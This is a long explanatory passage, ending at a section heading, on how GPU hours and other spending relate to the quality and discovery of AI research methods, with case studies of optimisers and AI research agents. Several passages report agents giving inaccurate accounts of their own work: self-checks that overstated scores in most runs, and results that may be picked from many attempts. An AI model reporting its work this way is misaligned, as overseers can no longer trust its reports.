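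A much larger source may come from computer vision. In 2026 CVPR, the leading conference in that field, required authors to submit a form about their compute, partly so that the organisers could learn how computational resources relate to research outcomes. CVPR's *Main Conference Program* (2026) reports 16,092 valid submissions and 4,089 acceptances. The forms were due with the supplementary materials, before decisions, so the data should include rejected papers, which almost every other source lacks. Reviewers never saw the forms, so the compute reported there could not influence them, although they might still have learned what hardware was used from the paper itself.

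The form has weaknesses for this purpose. Only the hardware section and a final verification are compulsory. Authors can choose whether to report the compute needed to reproduce the main result and the total used in development, including failed attempts. Completing these optional sections makes them eligible for efficiency awards, so researchers who used little compute have the most reason to complete them.

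The organisers also promise to delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference. This protects authors but leaves very little time to compare compute with citations, which take years to accumulate. The chairs have promised a full report, which could show how hardware relates to acceptance across thousands of submissions, and how processor time relates to acceptance for authors who volunteered their totals.

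## The compute behind methods that were widely adopted

Adoption by the developers of leading models is a stricter test of a method than citations, because these developers lose money on very expensive training runs if the method doesn't work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) takes methods that passed this test and estimates how much compute their inventors used.

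Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by capping compute. He chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their training in detail, and three earlier models on which they were based. From these he listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. He included only innovations that the developers had used or cited as inspiration.

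For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP needed to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the hardware where he could find it. The table shows some of his estimates, with a conversion to H100 hours at 40% utilisation.

| Method | Purpose | Year | FLOP | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into common fragments | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6 |
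| Transformer | Network design behind most language models | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 28 |
| AdamW | Adjusts a network's weights during training | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 12 |
| FlashAttention | Computes a costly step with less memory traffic | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 440 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balance model size against amount of data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 74,000 |
| DeepSeekMoE | Activates only part of a network for each word | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 84,000 |
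| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 270,000 |

Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these are ways to spread training over many chips. They leave the mathematics unchanged, so a few training steps are enough to test them, but the test may require a large cluster. ZeRO, which divides the data structures used to train a model among GPUs, used hardware with a combined peak of 50,000 TFLOP/s, equal to about 50 H100s. The GPU-hour count for this research would be close to zero, although few university groups could have done it.

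Barnett calculates that capping FLOP at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. He thinks these estimates overstate the effect of caps because researchers could have used their compute more carefully or run their hardware for longer.

However, the innovations that used little compute are mostly old. Ten of the innovations with a measurable FLOP count date from before 2022, and nine of those ten used less than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Of the eight from 2024, seven used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. None of these eight has a hardware figure, so the result for the hardware cap leaves out the newest work.

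Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, Barnett finds that FLOP grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The performance that a dollar buys grew by only about 1.3 a year, so spending per innovation must have almost doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. FLOP and hardware capacity are correlated in Barnett's data, so researchers may be running bigger experiments because they have bigger clusters, and the growth needn't mean that good ideas have become harder to find.

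### Gains that grow with scale

An experiment that uses little compute may be enough to find a method but still give a misleading estimate of its benefit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) study this problem using the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs *C* FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*). A test at any scale gives the right answer if *f* is constant, but small tests understate the gain at larger scales if *f* rises with *C*.

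The team first removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time. Most of them gave less than a twofold gain. Combined with the switch from the LSTM, the standard language-model design before the Transformer, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. An earlier estimate put total progress between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, far more than such small experiments could explain.

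Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), and fitted the equation

loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and no model can reduce it below an estimated 1.9. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's gain grows as *C* to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, where *C* is the LSTM's compute. The gain therefore nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in *C*. It rose from 7.9 to 29 within the range of the experiments, and reaches 352 when extrapolated to the compute of a leading model in 2023. These figures are for the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. Components added to the Transformer after 2017 barely changed the exponent, and neither did the choice between two older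 optimisers, Adam and SGD.

The other gain that grows with scale comes from changing how compute is split between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into model size. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that size and data should grow equally. If Chinchilla is right, Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain from switching of about 1% at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 22% at 10²⁰ and a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²². A group limited to runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP would hardly have noticed the difference.

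These two gains make up 88% of the progress that the team reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total, a factor of 3,360, is very uncertain because the team extrapolates from tiny models to more than ten thousand times as much compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

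The Transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in very small models, so its inventors could see that it was better without a large cluster, though they needed one to see how much better it would become. Chinchilla's correction of Kaplan's error, by contrast, was nearly invisible in small models, and in Barnett's catalogue it took about 2,600 times as much compute as the Transformer. Later researchers blamed the error partly on how Kaplan's team counted parameters and scheduled the start of training, which more careful small experiments might have corrected.

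Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods may do worse in small models and better in large ones. Researchers who test only at small scale would discard these, so nobody knows how many exist. Conversely, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites a paper claiming that filtering training data helps at small compute budgets but stops helping when compute is plentiful. Forethought also argues that larger experiments make some improvements easier to recognise, because a gain that grows with scale eventually stands out even against a carefully tuned competing method. Compute would then partly replace skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.

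An alternative that takes less compute is to run a method at several small sizes and measure how its gains change with size. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, which is at most 576 GPU hours. They could tell which methods' gains grew with size but could only roughly estimate how large those gains would become.

### Muon from a small contest to large models

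The Muon optimiser has a well-documented history, which makes it possible to separate the compute for discovering a method, confirming that it works at scale, and using it. An optimiser is the rule by which a training program changes a network's weights after each batch of data. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon treats a whole matrix of weights together:

*M*ₜ = μ*M*ₜ₋₁ + *G*ₜ

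*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − η × orth(*M*ₜ)

Here *G* is the gradient (which shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss), *M* is a running total of recent gradients, *W* is the weight matrix, and μ and η are constants that the researcher sets. A matrix can be broken down into directions, each with a strength. "Orth" keeps the directions of *M* but makes their strengths approximately equal, which stops a few strong directions from dominating what the network learns. Calculating this exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly.

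Keller Jordan and his collaborators introduced Muon in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the records. In October 2024, Muon reduced the best time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, which is 3.3 GPU hours per run.

That is the compute for one successful run, and the total for the whole discovery is unknown. According to Jordan, many of Muon's design choices came from a similar contest with small image-recognition networks. The idea of using this kind of matrix iteration came from a theoretical paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. But even a thousand full-length attempts at the language contest would have used only about 3,300 GPU hours.

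The first evidence of success in larger models was also cheap. Jordan used the contest's entire training recipe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and matched the performance of GPT-2 at that size for $233, compared with $576 for an earlier reproduction. This comparison covers all the contest's improvements together, so it doesn't isolate Muon's effect.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon's advantage shrank when their company, Moonshot AI, trained larger models on more text. The weights and the layers' outputs grew beyond the range that the number format could represent precisely. The team fixed this with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero at each step and is already part of AdamW. To check the fix, they trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) with AdamW and with both versions of Muon, and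 Muon with weight decay did best.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so each of these runs used about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 340 H100 hours at 40% utilisation, about a hundred times as much as a contest run. Liu and colleagues also rescaled Muon's updates so that settings tuned for AdamW would work without a new search. They then estimated that Muon needs about 52% of AdamW's training FLOP to reach the same performance, and used it to train Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight has 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token.

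*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the company Essential AI, further confirms Muon's advantage over AdamW, using models from 100 million to 4 billion parameters. Muon had a lower loss after any given number of steps and reached a target loss in less time. Training each model size once with each optimiser would take about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, excluding the runs needed to find good settings.

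Researchers still disagree about the size of Muon's advantage. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compares optimisers in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and finds that Muon and similar methods are 30–40% faster than a well-tuned AdamW, measured in training steps. This is less than the roughly twofold saving at Moonshot, perhaps because the two teams did not tune AdamW equally carefully. Another optimiser, Soap, overtakes Muon when models train on much more data relative to their size.

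It is also unclear whether Muon's advantage grows with scale. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports that, in a model of about 100 million parameters, loss falls faster with additional data under Muon than under SGD. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no such difference between Adam and SGD. Both results could be right because they concern different optimisers, but neither shows how Muon compares with AdamW in the largest models.

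The makers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon while these questions were still open. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now includes it and lets users choose between Jordan's and Moonshot's scaling of the updates. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes Muon's use in pretraining as increasing.

The table puts the different stages on one scale. The contest figures use the recorded running time. The others are converted from model size and amount of data, assuming H100s at 40% utilisation, whatever chips the teams used.

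| Stage | Work | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | One contest run with Muon | 3.3 |
| Discovery | A thousand such runs (hypothetical) | 3,300 |
| Confirmation | One of Moonshot's runs to test weight decay | 340 |
| Confirmation | Essential AI's models, one run per size and optimiser | 3,100 |
| Confirmation and use | Moonlight | 72,000 |
| Use | A run the size of Llama 3 405B (hypothetical) | 27 million |

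Even a small overhead adds many GPU hours to a run as large as the one in the last row. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival optimiser, cites a theoretical estimate that Muon's matrix multiplications would add 0.5% to the computation in such a run, or about 130,000 H100 hours. That is more than all of Moonlight's training. *Dion* argues that the real overhead would be higher, because existing programs repeat some of the work on many chips. But if Muon were 30% faster per step at this size, it would save about 6 million hours.

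### Do cheap discoveries show that GPU hours do not matter?

Histories like these suggest an argument that GPU hours are unimportant for research quality:

1. The methods that leading models use are the best available sample of important research.
2. Their inventors used little compute.
3. Finding important methods therefore takes little compute.
4. Confirming a method at scale is a separate matter, which adds little to the cost of the research.
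5. GPU hours therefore do not matter for research quality.

Use in leading models is a reasonable sign that a method is important, but it gives a selective sample. Barnett's catalogue excludes innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret, and all methods for training a model after pretraining. It is also more likely to include methods that improve very large models than those that mainly help a laboratory with four GPUs. Companies may also prefer their own ideas. DeepSeek, for example, had developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3.

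The Transformer, AdamW and Muon took little compute to invent, but the papers for most of the 2024 innovations in Barnett's list report more compute than half a dozen earlier breakthroughs combined.

The compute used in successful papers is weaker evidence of how much compute the search for their methods required. Barnett counts only experiments in the published papers, which leaves out preliminary runs and failures. He calls his estimates lower bounds on the compute researchers used, and suggests interviewing researchers to learn the ratio between reported and total compute. In Hao's survey, many authors had used more GPUs than their papers described, so the omission may be large.

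Even a complete record of the successful projects would leave out the groups that looked for something similar and failed. In optimiser research, for example, many groups have announced replacements for AdamW that hardly anyone went on to use.

| | Small projects | Large projects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 1,000 | 20 |
| GPU hours per project | 100 | 10,000 |
| Methods later adopted | 5 | 2 |
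| Success rate | 0.5% | 10% |
| Total GPU hours per adopted method | 20,000 | 100,000 |

Five of the seven adopted methods took only 100 GPU hours each, but a large project was twenty times as likely to succeed as a small one, so GPU hours predicted success very well. Small projects also used 200 times as many GPU hours per adopted method as the successful papers reported. They still produced more adopted methods per GPU hour than large projects did, which may be what a funder cares about most. Barnett's data cover only adopted methods, so they can't show which of these patterns holds in reality.

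Confirming that a method works can also take substantial compute. DeepSeek's own test of fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than the 6.6 × 10²² in the paper that introduced it. Its test of multi-token prediction used a little under half as much compute as the original research. When Moonshot tested Muon, it found and fixed a weakness that had not stopped the method from winning the contest. Whether such tests count as part of the discovery is partly a matter of definition, but a developer planning an expensive training run needs them.

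Even if every discovery had taken little compute, more might still have helped. When somebody invents a good method with 100 GPU hours, we don't know whether another 100 would have produced a better one, or produced it sooner. Nor does heavy use of compute show that a discovery needed it. Barnett points out that researchers with less compute might have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones earlier, so the 74,000 hours behind Chinchilla may be far more than the discovery required.

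## What further spending buys on one research problem

A team with a working first version of a method has to decide how many more GPU hours to spend on improving it. The obvious record to consult is a best-so-far curve, which plots the best score found against the compute used by then. Such curves typically rise steeply and then flatten, but scores drawn at random would produce the same shape. The shape alone therefore doesn't show how much the compute helped or whether the problem is nearly solved.

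### Why the best result so far rises and then flattens

Suppose a team tries *n* settings of a method and gets the scores *X*₁ to *X*ₙ. Its best result so far is

*M*ₙ = max(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ)

Another score either raises this maximum or leaves it unchanged, so the curve can't fall even if every later experiment is worse than the first. This holds only for the score the team uses to pick its best result.

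To see why the curve flattens, assume that the scores are independent draws from one distribution, and let *F*(*x*) be the chance that a single score is at most *x*. The chance that all *n* scores are at most *x* is *F*(*x*)ⁿ. The expected gain from one more attempt is

E[*M*ₙ₊₁ − *M*ₙ] = ∫ *F*(*x*)ⁿ × (1 − *F*(*x*)) d*x*

Here *F*(*x*)ⁿ is the chance that no attempt so far has passed *x*, and 1 − *F*(*x*) is the chance that the new attempt does. As *n* grows, *F*(*x*)ⁿ shrinks, and so does the gain. The chance that the next attempt sets a record is 1/(*n* + 1), because each of the *n* + 1 attempts is equally likely to be the best. After 100 attempts, a team needs another 100 for an even chance of a new record.

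Researchers use early results to choose later experiments rather than drawing at random. A good idea can raise all the scores that follow it, which shows up as a jump in the curve. So a flat stretch may mean that the team has exhausted one idea, and it doesn't show that no better solution exists.

Scores on new data can lag behind the best-so-far curve. Teams usually choose between settings using validation data and report the result on separate test data. A validation score combines the setting's true quality with some error. If both are normally distributed, the winner keeps, on average, a fraction of its validation lead equal to the score's reliability (the variance in true quality divided by the variance in validation scores). If quality and error vary equally, a setting that scores 4 points above average on validation data will score about 2 points above average on test data, so the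 test curve rises half as fast on average. The test curve can also drop at any step if the team replaces a good setting with a worse one that scored higher on validation data by chance. If the team keeps designing experiments around the same validation data, it may start fitting quirks of those data, and test performance can decline while the best-so-far curve keeps rising.

### When a larger budget changes the winner

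*Show Your Work* (2019), by Jesse Dodge's team, turned the best-so-far curve into a reporting standard for language-processing research. Researchers had been publishing the score of their best-tuned model without saying how many settings they had tried. Dodge's team asked them to report the expected best score at each tuning budget.

An author can estimate this without repeating the whole search. Sort the *B* scores from the search, from the lowest *v*₁ to the highest *v*_B. Then

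expected best of *n* = Σ *v*ᵢ × [(*i*/*B*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*B*)ⁿ]

The term in brackets is the probability that the *i*-th score is the best of *n* draws from the list, when the same score can be drawn more than once.

Suppose a steady method scores 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84 in five trials, and one that is sensitive to its settings scores 60, 68, 76, 84 and 90. The right-hand columns use an alternative estimate based on draws without repeats.

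| Settings tried | Steady method | Sensitive method | Steady, no repeats | Sensitive, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0 | 75.6 | 82.0 | 75.6 |
| 2 | 82.8 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 83.2 |
| 3 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| 5 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 84.0 | 90.0 |

If a steady method is the better choice for a group that can run one trial, and a less steady one is better for a group that can run five, both groups could publish honest comparisons and reach opposite conclusions. *Show Your Work* consistently found in its case studies that the best model depended on the budget. It also estimated how much tuning someone would need to expect the published scores of two earlier papers, and the amounts varied drastically.

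The formula tends to give slightly low estimates. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that it is biased and derived an unbiased alternative. In the table, the two estimates disagree at two trials about which method is ahead. But removing the bias doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. An unbiased estimate can vary more from one set of trials to the next, and with few trials that may do more harm than a small consistent error.

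### What luck alone adds

Training the same network twice usually produces two slightly different scores, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. Picking the best of many runs therefore raises the score even if the method doesn't improve.

Suppose every run has the same true mean μ and the scores vary normally around it with standard deviation σ. The chance that one run scores below μ + *z*σ is Φ(*z*), the normal distribution's cumulative probability, so the chance that all *n* runs do is Φ(*z*)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the median score of the best run. For ten runs, Φ(*z*) must be 0.5 to the power 1/10, or 0.933, so *z* is 1.50. For a hundred runs, it must be 0.993, so *z* is 2.46.

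The average is a little higher than the median, because an occasional very lucky run pulls it up:

expected best = μ + σ × ∫ *z* × *n* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*z*

where φ is the normal density. The table gives the value of the integral, and what it means for a method whose runs take 8 GPU hours each and vary by half a point.

| Runs | GPU hours | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain in points |
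|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 80 | 1.54 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 800 | 2.51 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 3.24 | 1.6 |

A group that tries 100 worthless changes to a standard method and runs the original once will, on average, report an improvement of 1.3 points. Across such groups, reported gains will grow with GPU hours.

The group can correct for this by training its winning version again from new random starting points. The average of the new runs is an unbiased estimate of how good the version is, because the luck of the first run doesn't carry over. With eight new runs of each of two methods, the standard error of the difference is σ × √(2/8), or half a standard deviation. A true difference of one standard deviation is then about the smallest the group could detect with any confidence.

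New test data correct for a different kind of luck, which comes from the choice of questions. If a model would get 80% right in the long run, its score on a 1,000-question test has a standard error of about 1.3 points from this source alone. Retraining doesn't remove this error if the group keeps using the same questions. A lucky training run can produce a model that really is better and does well on new questions too, but someone who trains another model by the same method shouldn't expect the same result. A claim about a method therefore needs both retraining and new questions, while a claim about one finished model needs only new questions.

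Readers can seldom apply these corrections because they don't know how many attempts the authors made. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Autonomous Research Agents* that a paper written by an AI system may rest on a result picked afterwards from many attempts. They examined 24 systems that automate research and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

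Repeat runs also use GPU hours, and they usually lower the score a group can report. Suppose two groups each use 800 GPU hours, one on 100 variants and the other on 20 variants and 80 repeat runs. The second group would know more about which variants work, even though the first would probably report a higher score.

### More spending by the same AI agent

AI research agents (language models with tools for planning, running and interpreting experiments) make the effect of extra spending easier to study, because researchers can run the same agent on the same problem many times. Most studies so far measure spending in money or tokens. Much of that spending goes to inference compute, the processor time an agent uses to read, reason and write, which can grow without any additional training runs.

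Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, built five problems from recent conference papers by removing each paper's method from its code. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 had to beat the best remaining older method. It had one GPU, 12 hours and $10 for model fees, and it attempted each problem three times. Its scores stopped improving after about nine hours. Giving the best run on each problem another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results, and most of the extra time went on retries.

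These were the best of three runs, so they had already benefited from luck and were harder to improve on. There was still plenty of room for improvement, because on four of the five problems the best run scored below an older method that the agent had in its files from the start. The agent beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs. That run also passed the original paper's result on one of the problem's two measures, but scored below the older method on the other.

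Judging by the transcripts, the curve may have flattened because the agent kept trying nearly the same method. In more than 20 runs on one problem, about how a network can learn new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent gave its methods different names but always combined the same two techniques. Further attempts of this kind do little to raise the best result. Even when Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the central idea of the missing method, it didn't beat the older methods, and on one problem its program never produced the artificial training data that the idea required. Letting the agent run experiments in parallel made its results worse, partly because it cancelled jobs whose logs were empty.

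*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that varied the reasoning effort of two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents had to build statistical models of how people behaved in an online word game. The experiment combined three levels of reasoning effort with two tasks, two scoring measures per task, two amounts of data and three ways of splitting the data, which gave 140 valid runs. From the lowest to the highest effort, median token use (excluding text stored from earlier steps) rose from 29,400 to 91,600 for Claude Code and from 69,600 to 170,500 for Codex. The agents' programs got longer but hardly better, and the rank correlation between tokens and score was 0.28 for Claude Code and 0.01 for Codex.

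He et al. found one clear exception. When Claude Code had to predict the players' rarer actions, its cost and score correlated at 0.71. The estimated effect of effort was slightly positive on all four measures, but none of these effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With 32 to 36 runs per measure and no configuration run twice, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

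Their stronger-sounding result, that more effort lowers "utility", follows largely from the definition. They define utility as standardised performance minus standardised cost and time. Effort raises cost very reliably, so utility falls unless performance rises about as reliably.

The agents' own checks were also unreliable for whole-game simulation. On one of that task's two measures, 83% of Claude Code's runs reported a better score than they got on the held-out games, and the overstatement didn't lessen with more effort. In the most extreme case, a maximum-effort run passed its own check, but almost every game its simulator produced broke the rules. A best-so-far curve drawn from the agents' own scores would have been misleading at every effort level.

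Extra spending helped in *ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 60 research projects from 11 sciences. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had only the goal and the data, raising its reasoning setting from "xhigh" to "ultra" raised its average score from 40.86 to 51.60 out of 100 and the cost of a full run from about $684 to $1,550. The score varied by only two to four points between repeated runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Extra reasoning may have helped more here than with the word-game models because these projects were longer and involved more decisions that it could improve. The word-game data, from 209 players, may also have left less to discover.

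Another way to spend more is to organise several copies of a model into a team. In *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026), six models each read seven recent language-processing papers and proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper, once alone and once as a team of two proposers, a critic and a leader. Including the cost of running the experiments, each set of five cost $23.93 for a team and $15.31 for a single model. Teams produced 0.71 more experiments per set that other AI models judged sound, valuable and new, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 1.52, so the benefit may be zero. Per $100, single models produced 13 such experiments and teams produced 11.

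### Spending and scores across different models

Comparisons between models don't isolate the effect of spending, because the models differ in ability as well as in cost. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave four systems the research questions of 30 published papers and checked how many of the findings they could rediscover. The score, F₁, combines the share of a system's claims that were right with the share of the paper's findings that it recovered.

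| System | Total model fees | F₁ (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with o4-mini | $8.90 | 31.9 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | $10.74 | 37.9 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | $2.21 | 41.9 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | $12.67 | 46.7 |

Wang and colleagues report a positive association between cost and performance, and describe Codex as an exception. With only four systems in the comparison, excluding Codex raises the correlation from 0.10 to above 0.99. Results also varied widely between runs. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

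On ASI-Bench, Claude Opus 5 scored 40.70 and cost $2,728, while GPT-5.6 Sol on its cheaper setting scored 40.86 for a quarter of the money. The Claude figure comes from a single run. Across these two results and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol on "ultra", cost and score correlate at about −0.1, even though GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on that more expensive setting.

A simple model shows how the ability of the models distorts such comparisons. Suppose that

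score = strength + *b* × log₂(spending) + noise

where *b* is the number of points that any one model gains by doubling its spending. Someone who pools different models and leaves out strength will estimate

pooled slope = *b* + covariance(strength, log₂ spending) / variance(log₂ spending)

If stronger models cost more, the second term is positive and the pooled slope overstates the benefit of spending. For example, a weak model might score 30 whether it spends $2 or $4, and a strong one 42 whether it spends $8 or $16. Neither improves with more spending, so *b* is zero. Across the four results, however, each doubling of spending goes with 4.8 more points, and the correlation is 0.89. If the strongest model is cheap, the pooled slope understates the benefit.

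A harder problem can also reverse the relation between compute and quality, by making agents use more tokens and still score lower. With step-by-step instructions, the agents that Zhou and colleagues tested used an average of 4.35 million tokens per project and scored 50.91. When the agents had only the goal and the data, which made the problem harder, they used 25% more tokens and scored 26.62.

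Dollar costs also distort comparisons because they depend on what companies charge. In the word-game experiment, Codex processed more new tokens than Claude Code but cost about a seventh as much per run, because most of Claude Code's bill was for rereading stored text. He and colleagues had to estimate Codex's bill from list prices.

Kanke's study is more useful on this point because it records GPU time. The same two AI systems ran everyone's experiments, with each experiment limited to one GPU for at most 45 minutes, and a second machine then reran the evaluation. Differences in GPU time therefore mainly reflect what the models proposed. The table covers models working alone, and the right-hand column counts experiments that AI reviewers judged both non-obvious and more than a check of the original paper.

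| Model | GPU minutes per experiment | Sound, valuable and new, out of 5 | Non-obvious and beyond the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15.0 | 2.57 | 21 of 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.5 | 3.00 | 20 of 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.2 | 2.43 | 3 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.2 | 3.33 | 2 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17.4 | 0.71 | 6 of 35 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 12.4 | 0.14 | 5 of 35 |

Across all six models, GPU time and the number of good experiments correlate at about 0.5. Most of this correlation comes from Luna and Muse Spark, smaller models that propose short and mostly poor experiments. Among the four larger models, the correlation is about 0.1.

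The proposals that took more than twice the GPU time were not clearly better on the main measure, since one of the two Claude models came first and the other came last among the four larger models. They were also much less original. However, Kanke reports that reviewers more often recommended a larger follow-up study for the Claude models' experiments. When the models worked alone, the Claude models' sound experiments also more often gave informative evidence for or against the hypothesis (67% and 87%, compared with 55% for Astra and 61% for Sol). The extra GPU time may have produced clearer answers to more predictable questions. AI models made all of these judgements, two of the three judges were among the models under study, and nobody has checked the results against human opinion.

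An agent with a larger experiment budget also has to choose which experiments to run. Each model ranked its own five proposals before seeing any results. Its top-ranked proposal was the one the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the first proposal the model had written down worked about as well as using its ranking.

### Spending on open-ended questions

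All the curves and scores above depend on a measure fixed in advance. Much research has no such measure, and part of the work is deciding what evidence would answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work. They gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and had it write its own paper on each. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and separate credits for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

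The agents did all the engineering without help, unlike the older agent in ResearchGym, which struggled to get its programs to work. The researchers nevertheless rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments and found that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

More money would probably not have saved these papers, because both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent and hours remaining. They had proposed directions close to those of the original authors but abandoned the most ambitious ones within the first ten hours, based on tests on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. Larger experiments, which the agents could still afford, might have shown that some of those ideas were worth keeping.

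Kirgis and colleagues also gave the agents a substitute for a score by telling them to send drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own review system never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, so more rounds of review used more tokens without changing the research.

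Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A review by one paper's authors is also a single opinion. But reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones, and both papers broke the conference's formal requirements, including the length limit. To check whether the agent's software caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex on the same budget, and saw nearly all the same failures.

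## How much results differ when GPU hours are equal

If GPU hours determined the quality of research, researchers given the same number of hours for the same problem would do about equally well. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with TasteVal, which gives people and AI models the same GPU, assistant and 40 hours. They wanted to measure experimental research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. *TastyBench*, an earlier project on the same subject, calls this tactical taste. TasteVal doesn't measure the separate skill of choosing what to research.

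### How TasteVal works

TasteVal has eight tasks, which include selecting training data, training and fine-tuning language models, and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that nobody can publish solutions, but they describe one task they didn't use. The contestant gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to pick 500 million to train a small language model. The training program is fixed apart from a few settings. The score is the model's average loss on clean text in those languages, so the contestant has to decide what to filter out, how to divide the budget between languages and how often to repeat text in the rarer ones.

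The contestant, whom Jaffe and Sherburn call the Researcher, describes experiments in words but never writes the code. A second agent, the Coder, implements each experiment, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. A separate AI monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions itself. The Researcher sees validation scores, but only the hidden test score counts.

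Each attempt ends after 40 GPU hours or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. GPU hours count only the time the GPU is busy, so time spent thinking while it is idle counts only toward the 120-hour limit.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts couldn't use AI to design or interpret their experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its expert baseline. The 20 AI models, released between 2023 and 2026, made six attempts at each task.

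### Two ways to compare a model with an expert

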